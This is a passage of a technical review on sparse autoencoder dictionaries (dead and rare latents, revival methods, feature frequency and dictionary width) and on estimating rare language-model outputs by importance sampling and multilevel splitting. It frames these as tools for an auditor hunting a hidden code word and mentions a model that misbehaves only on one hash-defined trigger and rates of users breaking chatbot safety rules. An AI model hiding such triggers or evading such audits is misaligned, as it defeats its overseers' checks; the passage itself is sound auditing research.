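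Centering does not protect latents from the sparsity penalty. In a centered ReLU autoencoder for Stable Diffusion 3.5, an image generator, no latents were dead at the start, but about 80% died during training under the strongest penalty. Bricken and colleagues also centered their autoencoders at the start, and the ultralow density cluster still formed. A low $\gamma$ therefore rules out only one cause of death.

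### Why the counts level off

Simon, Adams and Zou use 100,000 held-out examples because their dead-latent counts change little beyond that number. Their formula suggests that the counts level off because the largest signal grows very slowly with sample size, from about 3.7 standard deviations in 10,000 tokens to 4.8 in a million. At high $\gamma$, the shifts are spread much more widely than this increase, so few latents lie in the narrow range that only the larger sample can reach.

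That reasoning need not apply to a trained dictionary with millions of latents. The formula describes random encoder directions, whose scores are sums of many small influences. Training can turn a latent into a detector for one concept, and how often it fires then depends on how often the concept appears. The latent's highest score on text without the concept is a poor guide to its score on text that contains it.

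The number of live latents that stay silent in a given window also depends on the dictionary's width. The default dictionary in these experiments has 8,192 latents and an L0 of 64, so an average latent would fire about 780 times in 100,000 tokens. In the earlier example with 12 million latents and none dead, 68% were silent over 100,000 tokens and 9% over 10 million. A researcher can double the window several times to see whether the number of silent latents levels off. Even if it does, that doesn't prove the remaining ones are dead, because latents for much rarer concepts would not fire in any of those windows.

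### What reviving a latent shows

Several training methods make silent latents fire again by changing them, so a latent's revival is not evidence that it was working before.

Resampling replaces all of a silent latent's weights. At four points in training, Bricken and colleagues looked for latents that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps, or about 102 million activation vectors. For each one, they drew an input at random, favoring inputs that the autoencoder reconstructed badly. They pointed the latent's encoder and decoder directions at that input, set its encoder bias to zero, and made its encoder weights small so that it would fire only weakly at first.

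Ghost gradients retrain dead latents from their existing weights. Anthropic's January 2024 *Circuits Updates* applies them to latents that have been silent for 2 million tokens. It trains these latents to reproduce the autoencoder's reconstruction error, replacing ReLU with an exponential function so that even a latent with a negative score has some output and receives a training signal. This often left no dead latents. A month later, Anthropic reported that ghost gradients had helped greatly on one-layer models but made little difference in initial experiments on larger ones. It had also found a bug that briefly applied them to every latent at the start of training. Fixing the bug made the results slightly worse, so reviving dead latents may not have been the method's only benefit.

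AuxK, the extra loss term that Gao and colleagues use, trains dead latents on the reconstruction error. On each token it typically uses the 512 dead latents with the highest scores, gives their loss a weight of 1/32, and adds about 10% to training compute. Because it applies ReLU, latents with negative scores get no training signal from it. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) replaces that ReLU with a version that lets a small signal through for negative scores. In an artificial test with latents whose scores were always negative, only the modified version gave them a training signal.

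This explains why AuxK does not solve the large-mean problem. In one layer of ESM3, Simon, Adams and Zou found that AuxK reduced the share of dead latents from about 75% to 25%, while centering kept the share near zero. They concluded that AuxK mostly stops latents from falling below zero during training and does not revive those that started there.

*Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025), which trains a sparse encoder as part of an interpretability assistant, uses a more direct method. For each activation vector, the method finds the silent latents whose encoder directions match it best and moves those directions closer to it. Nearly a third of latents went silent during a 72-million-token run without this method, while over 90% stayed active with it.

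All these methods train a latent to respond to text in the training data, so a revived "marblewick" latent may now detect something else. The studies count how many latents fire again but don't compare what each latent detected before and after. A developer could save the weights before each revival and check how far the encoder direction moved. But an auditor has to keep the original weights fixed and try different text to find out whether the original latent works.

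Methods that keep latents from going silent can cause similar trouble. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes setting each latent's initial bias so that, in a dictionary of one million latents, it fires on 1% of tokens. Training then adds a small penalty whenever a latent does not fire, and Anthropic found this penalty extremely helpful against dead latents. But a good detector for a very rare concept would get the same upward push on almost every token, and might start firing on unrelated text. Extra measures are not always needed. A training recipe on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread omits both resampling and ghost gradients because fewer than 1% of latents are dead at the end of training.

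### Dying latents below a Zipf curve

Densities can also suggest which latents are about to go silent. Ayonrinde ranked latents from most to least active and fitted a Zipf curve, similar to the one that describes word frequencies:

$$\text{density} \propto \frac{1}{(\text{rank}+\beta)^{\alpha}}.$$

For autoencoders trained on GPT-2, $\alpha$ was about 1 and $\beta$ about 6.8. The curve fitted latents ranked 100 to 20,000 almost perfectly, but latents ranked below 20,000th fired much less often than it predicted.

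Ayonrinde calls a latent "dying" if it is in the least active quarter and its density is below 60% of the curve's prediction. For example, if the curve predicts 100 firings, a latent in that quarter that fires only 50 times is dying. The proposed cause is that latents firing less often receive fewer updates, become less useful and fire even less. An extra loss term like AuxK trains these latents before they go silent.

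The circle is plausible, but a latent's position below the curve does not show that it is caught in that circle. The model's rarest features may not follow the same curve as its common ones, so a real detector for an uncommon concept could easily fall below it. Tracking a latent's density through training would be better evidence, since a useless latent should fire less and less often while a working one should settle at the frequency of its concept.

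Ayonrinde also proposes an activation rule that makes every latent fire on a fixed number of its highest-scoring tokens in each batch. This leaves no dead latents, even in very wide dictionaries. But the rule also makes latents that represent no concept fire, so firing under this rule is no evidence that a latent detects anything.

### Testing a silent latent

For a latent with a fixed threshold, the most useful measurement is how far its scores stay below that threshold. The auditor can record the average, standard deviation and maximum of the latent's scores. The average includes both the bias and the shift due to the mean activation, so it reflects suppression that the bias alone would not show. The table gives made-up values for three latents, each silent over 10 million tokens. Distances are in standard deviations of each latent's own scores.

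| | Average score | Highest score | Encoder–decoder dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent A | 40 below threshold | 34.8 below | 0.02 |
| Latent B | 5.5 below | 0.3 below | 0.05 |
| Latent C | 9 below | 2.5 below | 0.95 |

Latent A is very probably dead. Its highest score is 5.2 standard deviations above its average, as expected for Gaussian scores in a sample of this size, and is far below the threshold.

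Latent B almost fired, but that isn't evidence that it represents a concept, because Gaussian scores with this average would cross the threshold by chance about once in 53 million tokens. B would probably fire in a larger window, which would prove that it is not dead, but it may still be as meaningless as the latents in the ultralow density cluster.

Latent C deserves inspection because its best score is 6.5 standard deviations above average, which Gaussian scores would reach in only about one window in 2,500. The text that produced the score may contain something related to the latent's concept. But if the auditor has 3,100 silent latents, about one would score this high by chance, and in a heavy-tailed layer like the one in ESM3, many more would. It is therefore better to compare C with other latents in the same layer than with a Gaussian distribution.

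This test can label a working latent dead. Suppose activation vectors have 4,096 dimensions and vary equally in all directions, and the latent's encoder direction has length one. The standard deviation of the latent's score is then the typical distance of activation vectors from their mean divided by $\sqrt{4096}=64$. A rare concept that moves the vector a tenth of that distance along the encoder direction raises the score by 6.4 standard deviations. If the latent's threshold is 7 standard deviations above its average score, it would fire on about 27% of tokens with the concept, but only about once in 780 billion tokens of other text.

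Proving that a latent is dead requires a limit on every activation vector the model can produce. If no realistic vector is more than a distance $R$ from the mean, the latent's score cannot exceed its average by more than $\lVert w_i\rVert R$, so the latent cannot fire if its threshold is further above the average than that. When $R$ is close to the typical distance, the threshold must be about 64 standard deviations above the average score, and latent A's is well below that. To make A fire, a concept would have to move the vector by more than 60% of the typical distance, which is unlikely for a single concept but not impossible.

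The encoder bias is weaker evidence of whether a latent is rare or dead. A very negative bias may be left over from a penalty that suppressed a useless latent, but a precise detector for a rare concept also needs one to avoid false firings. An encoder direction that points away from the mean activation lowers the latent's pre-activation, which can explain why it is silent, but the bias may have offset this effect during training.

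The dot product adds information about whether the latent ever learned anything. In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) found two groups of latents in autoencoders for three language models, one with dot products near 1 and the other near 0. The dot product correlated at 0.65 with how closely a latent matched one in a separately trained dictionary, but at only 0.32 with how well a language model could explain its firings, so it accounts for about a tenth of the variation in explanation scores. Latents that fired too rarely had no such score, so applying the result to silent latents is an extrapolation.

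The training method can also make the dot product meaningless. Resampling points a latent's encoder and decoder in the same direction before the latent has learned anything. Brzozowski and Chung forced the dot product to equal 1 for every latent throughout training. This nearly eliminated dead latents and improved reconstruction, but it would give latents A, B and C the same dot product.

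## Experiments with features of known frequency

A feature missing from a dictionary has no latent, so researchers cannot find it by inspecting the dictionary's weights. They need a separate list of concepts and their frequencies. They can get one by choosing concepts whose names they can count in text, or by creating artificial activations that contain features at chosen frequencies.

### Concept frequency and dictionary width

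Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs in their largest dictionary, which had 34 million latents, even though the model they studied, Claude 3 Sonnet, could list every borough. For each concept they searched for, they gave the model a short prompt ending in its name, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents with the highest values on the last token. Sonnet wrote an explanation of what each latent responds to, and a human rater judged whether the concept was the most important part of any explanation. This search would miss a latent that ranked sixth or lower, so the true share could be somewhat higher.

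They ran the same search for 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. They chose concepts with one-word names, few other meanings and widely varying frequencies. To measure frequency, they counted how often each name appeared with a space on either side in text similar to the autoencoders' training data. The count includes some false positives, such as "lead" when it does not refer to the metal.

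Common concepts nearly always had a latent and very rare ones seldom did. The frequency at which a concept had an even chance was roughly

$$f_{1/2} \approx \frac{1}{M_{\text{live}}},$$

where $M_{\text{live}}$ is the number of latents that fired during evaluation. The three dictionaries had about 1 million, 2.7 million and 12 million live latents, and in each the actual threshold was slightly lower than this formula gives. When Templeton and colleagues multiplied each concept's frequency by the number of live latents, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided.

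A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would therefore need a dictionary with about a billion live latents, about 80 times as many as the largest of the three dictionaries has. If 65% of latents were still dead, the full dictionary would have about 2.9 billion latents, or about 23 trillion parameters for activation vectors of 4,096 numbers. "Marblewick" appears about once in a billion tokens of business text, so probably none of the three dictionaries would have a latent for it.

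This is a long extrapolation from one-word concepts, and a feature's strength matters as well as its frequency. By the rough calculation in the first section, the gain from giving a feature a latent is $p\,(a^2-\lambda)$, so a code word that moves the activation vector very strongly could get a latent at a lower frequency.

The live count also leaves out some working latents for the rarest concepts a dictionary covers. In the largest dictionary, the threshold is about one token in 12 million, and a latent that fires only on the name of a concept at that frequency has a 43% chance of not firing in the 10-million-token evaluation window.

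Training data also has to grow. Templeton and colleagues reason that if an autoencoder needs a fixed number of examples to learn a feature, the number of training tokens should grow in proportion to the number of features. If it needed 1,000 examples, learning a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would require a trillion tokens. Ordinary quality scores may not show when the data is insufficient. In experiments on three language models, *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that latents in separately trained dictionaries kept matching substantially better with more data, while scores for how well the autoencoders functioned followed a different pattern.

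A concept without its own latent may still be present in the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues point out that a latent for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City. They also could not tell whether the frequency that matters is the one in the model's training data or the one in the autoencoders' training data, because the two datasets were very similar. The model may represent rare concepts more weakly, or the autoencoder may have seen too few examples of them.

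### A model of how latents get allocated

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as a decision about how to divide $N$ latents among features. They assume that each latent fires only when one particular feature is present, that its decoder direction lies in the space that feature occupies, and that different features occupy perpendicular spaces. The average loss is then a sum over features:

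$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N.$$

Here $p_i$ is the frequency of feature $i$, $n_i$ is the number of latents it receives, and $L_i(n_i)$ is the remaining loss on inputs that contain the feature.

For a discrete feature, which is either absent or present with strength 1, the first latent reduces the loss by $p_i(1-\lambda)$ on average, the same gain as in the rough calculation with $a=1$. A second latent adds nothing, so it is best to give one latent to each of the $N$ most common features when $N$ latents are available. In this model, widening the dictionary adds features strictly in order of frequency, which is roughly what Templeton and colleagues observed.

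Features with several dimensions can break this pattern. If a model places the days of the week on a circle, a few latents can reconstruct the circle roughly, and more latents can reconstruct it slightly better by each covering a shorter arc. Michaud and colleagues call this tiling. The loss then falls gradually with the number of latents $n$, for example as $L(n)=n^{-\beta}$, and another latent for a very common circle can reduce the loss more than the first latent for a rare feature.

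In a simulation, only the most common feature behaved this way and all others were discrete. Feature frequency fell with rank $i$ as $i^{-1.5}$. When $\beta$ was small, a dictionary of 100 million latents represented only 3 million features.

A short calculation shows how one feature can take up so many latents. The $n$th latent for the common feature reduces the loss by about $p_1\beta n^{-(1+\beta)}$, while the first latent for the $k$th most common feature reduces it by $p_1k^{-1.5}$. Training stops favoring the common feature when the two reductions are equal. With $\beta=0.1$ and 100 million latents, this happens when the common feature has about 96.7 million latents and 3.3 million other features have one each. If every latent represented a different feature, the rarest feature in the dictionary would be about 1/160 as common as it is here. A dictionary ten times as wide would represent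 only about five times as many features. This happens without any dead latents, since all 100 million fire and reduce the loss.

More generally, suppose frequencies fall as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and every feature has the loss curve $n^{-\beta}$. If $\alpha<\beta$, the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of latents, $N$. If $\beta<\alpha$, it grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$, so the share of latents that goes to new features shrinks as $N$ grows.

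### Evidence on tiling in real dictionaries

Michaud and colleagues could not determine whether real dictionaries behave this way, because neither $\alpha$ nor $\beta$ is known. To estimate $\alpha$ roughly, they sorted the latents of two public Gemma dictionaries by density and found that density fell with rank to the power $-0.74$ in one and $-0.57$ in the other. They suggest that this means $\alpha$ is between 0.5 and 0.7. But the power in their formula is $-(1+\alpha)$, so these slopes would make $\alpha$ negative, which would suggest the harmless case. Neither reading is reliable, because tiling would flatten the curve by giving many latents similar densities. A more speculative estimate of $\alpha$, based on how language models improve with size, is 0.07 or 0.34.

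$\beta$ depends on the feature's shape. When Michaud and colleagues trained autoencoders on points from the surface of a sphere with six to eight dimensions, $\beta$ was about 0.05, and adding latents kept reducing the loss up to at least 10,000 latents. When the points also varied in their distance from the center, as they would if a feature's strength varied, the improvement stopped at about two latents per dimension. They consider varying strength more realistic, and this result is probably the best argument that tiling does not use up the latents in real dictionaries.

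Tiling should also leave many latents with nearly identical decoder directions. In public dictionaries for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, few latents had a very close neighbor. An image model's dictionary had more such latents, but they could be plain duplicates.

In one Gemma dictionary of about 262,000 latents, a small group of latents each had a nearest neighbor with a cosine similarity above 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. In every case, the neighbor was dead, meaning it did not fire once in more than 250 million tokens. Many of the live latents in these pairs respond to single digits or letters. Michaud and colleagues wonder whether training began to tile some feature with similar latents, then killed one of each pair because that reduced the number of firings. If so, these dead latents are spare copies, not detectors of rare concepts.

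### Planted features

With artificial data, researchers know every feature and when it is present. *SynthSAEBench* uses 16,384 feature directions in a 768-dimensional space. Some features are correlated, and some form hierarchies in which, for example, a feature for a dog breed can be present only when the feature for dogs is. It recommends dictionaries of 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features, because real dictionaries probably also have fewer latents than the model has features.

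The benchmark pairs latents with planted features one to one and averages the cosine similarity of their directions. It also scores each latent as a detector of the feature it matches best. Matryoshka autoencoders, which train the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct activations on its own, had the best detection score, an F1 of about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained with the correct labels reached 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained the information needed to detect them.

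These scores are averages over latents or matched pairs, so planted features without a latent do not lower them. A dictionary of the recommended width could therefore score perfectly even though at least 12,288 features, or three-quarters of the total, have no latent of their own.

The benchmark also barely tests rare features. Its lowest base firing probability is $5\times10^{-4}$, or one sample in 2,000, so even the rarest feature should appear about 100,000 times in the 200 million training samples. That rate is five times a 0.01% frequency floor and about 6,000 times the frequency of a concept at the threshold of Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary. Lowering all the probabilities left the ranking of the methods broadly the same, but no feature in the benchmark has a firing probability close to one in a million.

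Every planted feature in the benchmark is fairly common, which makes some of the latents counted as dead easier to interpret. At low L0, some of these latents still fired occasionally, but too rarely to be good detectors of any planted feature. In a language model's dictionary, a latent that fires equally rarely could be a good detector of a rare concept.

Having as many latents as features does not guarantee recovery either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) planted 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and gave each autoencoder exactly 3,200 latents and the correct L0. When all features were equally common, a TopK autoencoder recovered nearly all of them. When frequencies varied, every type of autoencoder tested recovered only the most common features. The allocation model would predict full recovery in both cases, but it assumes perpendicular features and perfect training. With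 32 times as many features as dimensions, the features in this experiment interfere with one another.

Preventing dead latents can somewhat improve the recovery of rare features. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) divided 16,384 planted features into five groups by frequency and trained dictionaries of the same size. Methods that revive dead latents improved recovery even in the rarest group. A new training method, BeFOND, did better in all five groups, although this comparison used a single random seed. The experiment counts a feature as recovered if some latent's direction has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it, whereas *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) uses a stricter definition that requires a similarity of at least 0.9 and a detection F1 of at least 0.8.

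Labeled photographs provide a check on real data. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trained autoencoders on an image model's activations for 56,300 fish pictures, then compared the latents with hand-labeled body parts in another 4,600 pictures. The latents detected common parts more precisely than rare ones, which were much harder to recover.

### Training on targeted text

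If a dictionary's chance of including a feature depends on the feature's frequency in the autoencoder's own training data, changing that data should help. Suppose a medical term appears once in 10 million tokens of web text, always in medical documents, which make up 1% of that text. In a collection of medical documents alone, it appears once in 100,000 tokens. If Templeton and colleagues' relation carries over, a dictionary trained on that collection would need about 100,000 live latents, instead of 10 million, for an even chance of including a feature for the term. Changing the autoencoder's data while keeping the language model fixed can also help separate the effects of frequency in the autoencoder's training data and in the language model's, which Templeton and colleagues could not do.

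In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) started from an existing 16,384-latent autoencoder for Gemma 2B and a 9,200-token sample of physics text. They used the sample to search a large web collection for similar documents, retrieved 13.9 million tokens, and continued training the autoencoder on them. For comparison, they continued training another copy on the whole collection.

Each dictionary's word coverage was measured by listing the ten tokens that each latent's decoder direction most strongly pushes the model to predict. The specialized dictionary covered a much larger share of the rare tokens in physics papers, many of them physics terms. This is good evidence that targeted data shifts latents toward rare vocabulary, but the test doesn't measure whether a latent fires when the concept appears.

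They also changed the loss so that training would pay more attention to badly reconstructed tokens. The tilted loss for $N$ tokens is

$$\tilde{\mathcal{L}}(t)=\frac1t\,\ln\!\left(\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\,t\mathcal{L}(x_j)}\right).$$

As $t$ approaches zero, the tilted loss becomes the ordinary average, and as $t$ grows, it approaches the largest single loss. Suppose 999 tokens have a loss of 1 and one rare token has a loss of 10. The rare token gets 0.1% of the weight in the ordinary average and 89% at $t=1$.

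With tilting, rare tokens made up more of the covered vocabulary, and a language model's explanations of the latents predicted their firings more accurately. But the latents also fired on a broader range of text, so a firing was weaker evidence of a specific rare concept.

Muhamed and colleagues also tried to remove gender information from a classifier that distinguishes professors from nurses by their biographies. Its training data had only male professors and female nurses. They deleted latents related to gender and measured accuracy in the worst of the four combinations of gender and profession. Accuracy was 88.5% with the specialized dictionaries and 76.0% with general ones, although retraining the classifier nearly closed the gap. Gender is common in biographies, so this is not a test of rare concepts.

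In a variant of the experiment that is closer to the problem of missing features, cutting the general dictionaries from 32,768 latents to 4,096 lowered the worst-group accuracy to 48.6%. Training the small dictionaries further on 8 million tokens, retrieved using just five example biographies, raised it to 78.8%, so targeted data made up for most of the lost width.

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) later extended the idea to a whole subject area in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, training autoencoders for Gemma 2 models entirely on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. These autoencoders explained 15% to 20% more of the variance in the activations than general-purpose ones of the same width, and included latents for concepts such as infectious mononucleosis. But a term that appears once in 10 million tokens of medical text would occur only about five times in that training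 set.

Specializing a dictionary can also remove latents it already had. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, retrained a general autoencoder on United Nations debates, and the variance it explained on general text fell from 72% to 52%. Their alternative keeps the original dictionary fixed and trains 1,024 extra latents on its reconstruction error, where missing features show up. The extra latents raised explained variance from 46% to 73% on Russian text and from 57% to 72% on chemistry text, with almost no change on general text.

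Explained variance mostly reflects a domain's common features, so neither result shows how rare a feature the new latents can capture. All these methods also require someone to choose the domain or supply examples. Invoices would be an obvious choice for the auditor, but a search for documents similar to ordinary invoices may not retrieve any that contain "marblewick".

### Missing features without dead latents

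A dictionary can have very few dead latents and still represent features badly. In *SynthSAEBench*, autoencoders that choose their latents one at a time, by a method called matching pursuit, reconstructed the activations best and never had dead latents. But their latents matched the planted features poorly, because the autoencoders used the overlap between feature directions to improve reconstruction without learning the features.

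A latent for a concept can also fail to fire on some examples of it. For instance, a latent for words beginning with S may stay off on "short" because the latent for "short" also encodes the first letter. Researchers call this absorption, and the sparsity penalty rewards it because one latent fires instead of two. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured absorption in dictionaries of 65,536 latents for Gemma 2 2B. Among the methods compared, OrtSAE pushes decoder directions apart, while the paper's own method, C²R, discourages latents with similar directions from sharing a concept.

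| Method | Dead latents | Absorption rate |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.06% | 19% |
| Matryoshka | 0.10% | 4% |
| C²R | 0.90% | 7% |
| OrtSAE | 4.61% | 8% |

The method with the fewest dead latents had by far the most absorption, so choosing the dictionary with the lowest percentage of dead latents would have meant choosing the one whose general latents had the most gaps.

Jin and colleagues also checked whether absorption is worse for rare features, using the 26 initial letters. The correlation between a letter's frequency and its absorption rate was 0.30, which was not statistically significant. With only 26 points, the 95% interval runs from about $-0.10$ to $0.62$. Rare letters such as Q, J and X had absorption rates below 10%. The test makes it unlikely that absorption is much worse for rare letters, but it provides little evidence about concepts that appear at most once in a million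 tokens, because even words beginning with X appear many times in 10 million tokens.

In Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary, eliminating dead latents could do little for the rarest concepts. If every silent latent learned a feature, the frequency at which a concept has a 50% chance of having a latent would fall from about one token in 12 million to one in 34 million. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would still be about 30 times rarer than that.

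## Estimating model outputs too rare to sample

Estimating a probability $p$ by random sampling with a typical error of 10% takes about $100/p$ samples. *SCARCE* (2026), a method for estimating how often users get a chatbot to break its safety rules, puts the number at about 10 million model runs for a probability of $10^{-5}$. An event that happens once in a billion inputs would take 100 billion. Methods that need fewer runs either make the event more common in the sample and correct for the change, or extrapolate from less extreme events that do occur.

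### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different source, in which the event is more common, and gives each input a weight to compensate. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of input $x$ in the source of interest, $q(x)$ its probability in the substitute source, called the proposal, and $A$ the set of inputs that cause the event. Multiplying and dividing by $q(x)$ gives

$$P(A)=\sum_{x\in A} p(x)=\sum_{x\in A} q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\approx\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\mathbf 1[x_i\in A],$$

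where the $x_i$ come from the proposal. An input that is 500 times as common in the proposal as in the original source counts 1/500 as much. The estimate is right on average if the proposal can produce every input in $A$ that the original source can.

The simplest version is to oversample suspicious text. Suppose 0.1% of the invoice firm's documents are suspicious because they contain words nobody recognizes. The auditor draws 5,000 documents from this group and 5,000 from the rest. Each suspicious document has a weight of $0.001/0.5=0.002$, and each ordinary one has a weight of $0.999/0.5=1.998$. If a latent fires in 50 suspicious documents and no ordinary ones, it fires in an estimated $50\times0.002/10{,}000$ of all documents, or one in 100,000. A plain sample of 10,000 documents would include only about ten suspicious ones, so the latent would probably not have fired in any of them.

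This estimate depends on the auditor correctly guessing where the latent fires. The latent did not fire in any of the 5,000 ordinary documents, but by the rule of three it could still fire in up to 0.06% of ordinary documents, which is 60 times the estimate. A plain sample of 10,000 documents with no firings would have given a bound half as high. If the latent had fired in one ordinary document, that document's weight would have raised the estimate about twentyfold.

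*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) searches for a good proposal instead of guessing one. The method runs a model on a small number of inputs, learns which kinds tend to produce errors, shifts the proposal toward them, and repeats. The final estimate uses the weights described above. The estimates were precise enough to compare models that were all more than 99.9% accurate, and whose failure rates differed by a factor of up to 2.4.

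A search can also find only part of the event. Suppose an event can happen in two ways, each with probability $10^{-6}$. The search finds one of them, so the proposal produces that one half the time and the other with probability $10^{-9}$. With 10,000 samples, the estimate is almost always close to $10^{-6}$, which looks very stable but is half the true value. In about one run in 100,000, the other way turns up with a weight of 1,000 and raises the estimate to about 0.1. The estimates therefore average to the true value over many runs, even though no single run gives it.

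Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) call this problem under-coverage in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. The weights can even have infinite variance, which makes the usual error bars meaningless. In *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures*, Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026) restrict the proposal to keep the variance finite, but warn that this does not guarantee a stable estimate from a limited number of samples.

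### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. It needs a score $s(x)$ that measures how close an input is to causing the event, which happens when the score reaches $\tau$. For increasing levels $L_1<L_2<\dots<L_K=\tau$,

$$P(s\ge\tau)=P(s\ge L_1)\prod_{k=2}^{K}P(s\ge L_k\mid s\ge L_{k-1}).$$

Nine factors of 0.1 multiply to one in a billion. A researcher draws 1,000 random inputs, often called particles, and sets the first level so that the top 100 pass it. Copies of those 100 replace the 900 that failed. The researcher then changes each copy at random, using a rule that preserves the original input distribution but rejects any change that takes the score below the level. This gives 1,000 inputs above the first level, and the top 100 of these set the second level. Nine stages take about 9,000 evaluations.

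If the particles in each stage were independent, the result would have a typical error of about 29%. Plain sampling would need about 12 billion evaluations to match that. In practice, the particles are partly copies of one another, which makes the error larger. Researchers may therefore have to change each copy several times, which requires extra evaluations.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used this method to estimate how often random prompts make a model produce extremely long or repetitive answers. They kept the best 100 of 1,000 prompts at each stage. For the open model Qwen3-14B, the repetition score rose from 0.38 to 0.57 and then 0.65 over three levels, out of a maximum of 1. In the last set, 41% of prompts passed the target of 0.99, so the estimate was $0.1^3\times0.41$, or about 0.04%. This took 3,700 evaluations,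 with 1,000 for the first set of prompts and 900 for each of the three later sets.

Their estimates also depend heavily on the source of the prompts. They built prompts from the vocabulary of a small language model, and choosing a different small model changed some estimates by a factor of up to 100. They also warn that ties in the score can bias the result, because a level cannot pick out the top 10% of inputs when half of the inputs have the same score.

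### Wu and Hilton's benchmark

Wu and Hilton built a benchmark for this problem in language models. The model reads a short text whose tokens are drawn independently from a known distribution, and outputs the token with the highest score, or logit. The task is to estimate how often it outputs one particular token. To get reference values, they ran each of three small models on $2^{32}$ random inputs (about 4.3 billion) for each of eight distributions. They then allowed each estimation method only $2^{16}$ model runs (about 65,500). With that budget, an event of probability $10^{-5}$ happens 0.7 times on average in plain sampling, and one of probability $10^{-9}$ almost never happens.

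Two of the methods use importance sampling to search for inputs that produce the target output. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) uses the model's gradients to estimate how much each token at each position would raise the target's logit, then samples the helpful tokens more often. It chooses each token independently, so it can miss tokens that raise the logit only in combination. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) can find such combinations because it takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing tokens and favoring inputs with a higher target logit.

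The third, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), doesn't search for inputs. It collects $n$ activation vectors from just before the model computes its logits and whitens them, which also leaves their directions uncorrelated. It then splits each vector into a part $a$ along a direction that favors the target token and a remainder $b$. Pairing every $a$ with every $b$ gives $n^2$ artificial vectors,

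$$u_{ij}=a^{(i)}+b^{(j)},$$

and the estimate is the share of them for which the target token has the highest logit. With 65,536 real vectors, there are 4.3 billion pairs, as many as the inputs behind the reference values.

QLD assumes that $a$ and $b$ are independent, but whitening only makes them uncorrelated. Suppose the model outputs the target only when both parts are unusually large, and each is that large on one input in 10,000. QLD would estimate a probability of one in 100 million. The true probability could be anywhere from zero, if the two are never large together, to one in 10,000, if they are always large on the same inputs.

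Wu and Hilton found that the searches did better than QLD, and that all of these methods did better than plain sampling. They still see a need for methods that do not search, because some inputs are practically impossible to find. For example, SHA-256 turns any input into a 256-bit number that looks random. If a model misbehaved only when this number had one particular value, no known search would find an input that triggers the misbehavior. Treating the number as random gives a probability of $2^{-256}$ without a search.

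### Splitting activations instead of text

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same benchmark, with target probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. In their tests, ITGIS and MHIS often found no input that produced the rarest target tokens, so their estimates for those tokens were zero.

This seems to contradict the earlier ranking because the two studies scored the methods differently. Wu and Hilton used a loss that becomes infinite when an estimate is zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to known true probabilities. An auditor cannot make that adjustment, because the true probability is what the auditor is trying to find.

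Parulekar and Liu's own method applies multilevel splitting to activation vectors. The score is the target token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token, so the target becomes the model's top token when the score reaches zero. They fit a Student-t distribution to real activation vectors, draw particles from it, and move them in small steps guided by the distribution's gradient. A Student-t produces extreme values more often than a Gaussian, and in tuning, Gaussian versions typically had about five times the loss. Because activation vectors change continuously, the method can approach the target gradually, which is difficult with discrete words.

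Their replacement for the loss stays finite at zero. For a true probability $q$ and an estimate $p$, it is

$$B_\varepsilon(q\mid p)=\int_q^p\frac{t-q}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt.$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero, and $\alpha$ controls how much more the loss penalizes underestimates than overestimates. When they average over tokens, they also multiply each loss by $q^{\alpha-2}$, so that a tenfold error counts about equally however rare the event is. The table gives the weighted loss for an event with a true probability of one in a billion, using their values of $\varepsilon$.

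| | Estimate ten times too low | Estimate ten times too high | Estimate of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha=1.5$ | about 3 | about 3 | 30 |
| $\alpha=2$ | 6.7 | 1.4 | about 3,000 |

With $\alpha=1.5$, splitting beat all other methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. With $\alpha=2$, QLD won. QLD tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, and this setting penalizes overestimates only lightly. An auditor who must not miss a dangerous behavior might therefore prefer QLD even though it is less accurate overall, while someone who has to investigate every alarm might prefer splitting.

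All of this evidence comes from models with one, two or four layers and activation vectors of 512 numbers. Any error in the fitted distribution also carries over into the estimates from splitting. On text made of hexadecimal characters, some estimates were far too low, which Parulekar and Liu traced to the fitted distribution having the wrong tails. The sampler can also reach activation vectors that no text would produce, and then part of the estimated probability belongs to events that cannot happen.

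### Tests on larger models

Researchers have since estimated a somewhat different kind of rare output in larger models. Wu and Hilton varied the input and always took the model's most likely token. Language models usually sample tokens at random, so a fixed prompt can also lead to a rare output.

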